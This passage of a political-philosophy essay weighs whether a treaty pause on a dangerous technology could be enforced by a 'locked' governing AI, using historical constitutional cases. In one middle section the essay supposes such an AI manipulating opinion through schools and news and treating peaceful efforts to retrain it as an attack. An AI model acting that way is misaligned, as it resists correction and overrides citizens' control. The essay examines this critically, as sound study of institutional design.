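Present models would struggle to meet this standard, since Deeks and Hollis found that some gave plausible legal reasons that had not produced their answers, though future systems might do better. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy*, raise a similar concern about machine learning in today's public offices, where decisions should rest on reasons the public can find out. They think the damage depends on how officials use a system and whether the institutions around it still give reasons. B could meet much of this concern by having AI monitor the laboratories while a human tribunal decided what counted as a breach and published its reasoning.

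An AI could also treat like cases alike and give everyone a hearing. But a fair procedure normally gives citizens an equal share in controlling those who govern them, and they have no such control over a system they cannot remove. If they can remove it, they can end the pause by doing so, and A must again rely on B's voters.

Consent raises the same difficulty, because a referendum could give the founding generation's consent but not their children's. Some philosophers have argued that people consent to a government by staying in its territory, but that is unconvincing when leaving is hard. If every state had joined the pause, an emigrant would find the same ban wherever she went. She might not be able to escape it by settling in space either. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution would watch others closely enough to stop them from leaving its domain to settle uninhabited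 regions.

### Citizens who want a different policy

Suppose that in year thirty, 60% of B's adults want to end the pause. In a democracy, they can elect a government that will give notice. If the state is locked, the governing AI has to either change their minds or prevent them from acting.

The AI could argue honestly, by publishing the evidence for the ban and letting opponents reply, but nothing anyone said would change its goal. If it also ran the schools and the news services, it could shape opinion for decades. A poll in year forty showing 80% support for the pause would then be poor evidence that B's citizens had freely accepted it.

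The number of people needed for surveillance used to limit what a government could do. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people, but the regime still fell that autumn. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could use loyal AI systems, far outnumbering its human subjects, to watch potential challengers cheaply.

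A state has to watch different things depending on what it has locked. To enforce a ban on one technology, B has to inspect laboratories and track equipment, but people who want to end the ban can still hold meetings, publish articles and stand for parliament. A lock on B's basic goals is more intrusive, because a popular movement might win over the engineers who could retrain the AI. The AI would therefore have reason to treat peaceful organising as an early stage of an attack on it.

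Silencing people can also strengthen their cause. In 1836 the US House of Representatives voted to set aside all petitions against slavery without discussing them. The number of petitions rose sharply, many of them from people who had cared more about free speech than about slavery, and the House dropped the rule in 1844. A state with far better surveillance might manage to suppress such opposition. But citizens with no lawful way to change a policy have more reason to sabotage data centres or seek help abroad, so A could not assume the country was secure just because it was quiet.

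A's citizens might also object to the agreement. If B jailed people for opposing a pause that protected A, A's government would be benefiting from the repression, and a party in A could win votes by promising to end the agreement.

### Locking only the restraint

B could lock the ban and leave everything else to its voters. Germany has done something similar without AI. Its constitution puts human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment but leaves ordinary policy to elections. In a 1990 treaty, the two German states confirmed that a united Germany would not make or possess nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. That promise has no end date, and every government since has kept it. No secret police stops Germans from publicly calling for a nuclear bomb, and a few have done so.

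Germany's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons has been fairly easy to keep, because the United States has protected it with American nuclear weapons and most Germans have not wanted a bomb. Germany could still break the promise, so its example supports making narrow promises more than it supports making narrow restrictions that no majority could repeal.

An older American case shows that a narrow limit on later governments can work as intended and still protect a great wrong. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any earlier amendment to change this. Congress kept the bargain and banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. In the meantime, slave traders brought in tens of thousands of Africans. The end date did at least let opponents prepare a ban.

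Keeping the lock narrow is also difficult. It would protect very little if a later parliament could abolish the inspectors who enforce the pause, so it would also have to cover part of B's budget, its criminal law and the design of its AI. For a technology used in medicine and industry, the lock might reach much further.

The wording is also likely to age. Elkins and colleagues note that 11 of the 78 articles in Germany's constitution of 1871 dealt with railways and telegraphs. A ban defined by today's computer chips could look just as dated in year forty. B could use broader wording, such as "any technology that allows one state to dominate another", but then the system that enforced the ban would decide what it covered.

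### Who may end the ban

A state can fail by binding itself too little or too much, and *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (2005) describes governments as having to steer between the two. For the pause, that means choosing who can end it and by what procedure.

| Rule for ending the ban | Main risk for A | Main risk for B's later citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can end it | B discards it in a coup or revolution | A mistake becomes permanent |
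| It lapses unless both states renew it | A race begins as the deadline approaches | The government trades away renewal for other gains |
| B can end it by a supermajority | A large majority in B turns against it | A minority keeps a ban that most people reject |
| It ends only if the other parties agree | B breaks it because A will not release it | Foreign governments decide for them |

Renewal comes closest to what Jefferson wanted. If the fifty-year pause needed renewal every ten years, it would have to be renewed four times, and each renewal would need about a 95% chance of success to keep A's total risk below 20%. A lapse would harm A less than a secret breach, since A would know the date and be free to act too. But because both states would know the date, each would want a head start in case the other refused to renew. Madison similarly predicted that people would fight over property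 when its legal protection was about to expire.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which removed the danger that it would lapse. The extension also removed an opportunity for states without nuclear weapons to press nuclear-armed states to disarm.

B could instead require a vote every ten years and let the ban continue unless a majority voted to end it. That would answer much of Jefferson's complaint about repeal, because factions could not keep the question off the agenda. If a majority voted to end the ban, it might stay in force for another five years so that A could adjust. The citizens would keep the final say, and A would get advance warning that inspectors could not provide.

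A supermajority requirement gives A more protection. Madison accepted that a society could agree to require more than a bare majority. But if ending the ban took two-thirds of the vote, 35% of voters could keep it against the wishes of the other 65%. Waldron points out that if the fear is a brief panic, a delay would deal with it and leave majority rule intact. Norway uses both methods. Its parliament has to wait until after an election to vote on a proposed constitutional amendment, which gives voters a chance to choose who will decide. The amendment then needs a two-thirds majority.

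Requiring the other parties' consent protects A most, but B's citizens would then depend on governments that they cannot vote out. Mistakes also become harder to correct as the number of parties grows. Suppose five states have a pause that has become pointless, and each independently has an 80% chance of recognising this. The chance that all five agree to end it is only 33%, whereas the chance that at least four do is 74%. Requiring only four votes also makes the states more likely to end a pause that is still needed. If each state had a 20% chance of wanting to do so, the chance of ending the pause would rise from about 0.03% under unanimity to 0.7% with four votes. That increase seems small compared with the improvement in ending pointless pauses.

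Parties that benefit from a rule may refuse to let it change even when they understand that it is unfair. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, still has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. A could likewise refuse to release B from the pause simply because it kept B weak.

Some existing rules combine these methods. A 1991 protocol bans mining in Antarctica. Until 2048, the states that govern the continent can change the ban only unanimously. After that, any of them can call a conference, where a change can be proposed by a majority that includes three-quarters of the states that governed the continent in 1991. If the change has not taken effect after three years, a state can leave on two years' notice. The ban has held so far, though nobody has had much to gain from mining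 there. In a ban on a decisive technology, the right to leave would be the weak point, because one departure could make the other states' restraint useless.

### What later generations are owed

The long reflection is meant to keep humanity's options open by postponing irreversible choices. A temporary ban is consistent with that aim, even though it may seem to close an option, because a state that holds back for a year can still go ahead the next. But building a machine that will enforce the ban for ever is one of those irreversible choices.

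A defender of the machine could reply that it is worth giving up one option to protect the rest, since the first state to break a weaker ban might close every option for everyone else. That is a good reason to make the ban hard for one state to break, but not to stop all the states from ending it together once they have finished reflecting. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution with a goal they could not later change. But the founders might keep the power to change it for themselves and deny it to their successors.

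Waiting closes some options too. If the banned technology would have cured a fatal disease, lifting the ban later won't help the people who died of it during the pause. The founders impose losses whether or not they ban the technology, so they owe later generations a fair chance to find out whether the choice was right. B and A could pay for research on the danger, including work by critics of the ban, and preserve the evidence that persuaded the founders. Without that evidence, people in year forty might keep an unnecessary ban out of habit, or end a necessary one because nothing had gone wrong.

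The terms might also be too weak. If scientists in year twenty discovered a second route to the same weapon, B's citizens would need to extend the ban quickly. A rule that made every amendment difficult would block that as well.

The treaty should also say what happens to the burdens if the ban turns out to be a mistake. A deposit held abroad resembles the public debts that worried Jefferson, because the people who would lose it never agreed to it. If A and B agreed in year thirty that the danger was imaginary, the deposit should go back to B, which could use some of it to compensate the towns that the pause had hurt.

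The hardest case arises when B's citizens conclude that the ban is wrong and A refuses to release them. Under Jefferson's theory, they could leave once most of the founders were dead, but under Madison's they would first have to consider how much A's restraint had benefited them. A gave up its own chance to develop the technology because it relied on B's promise, so even if B's citizens have a right to leave, they owe A open notice and enough time to protect itself.
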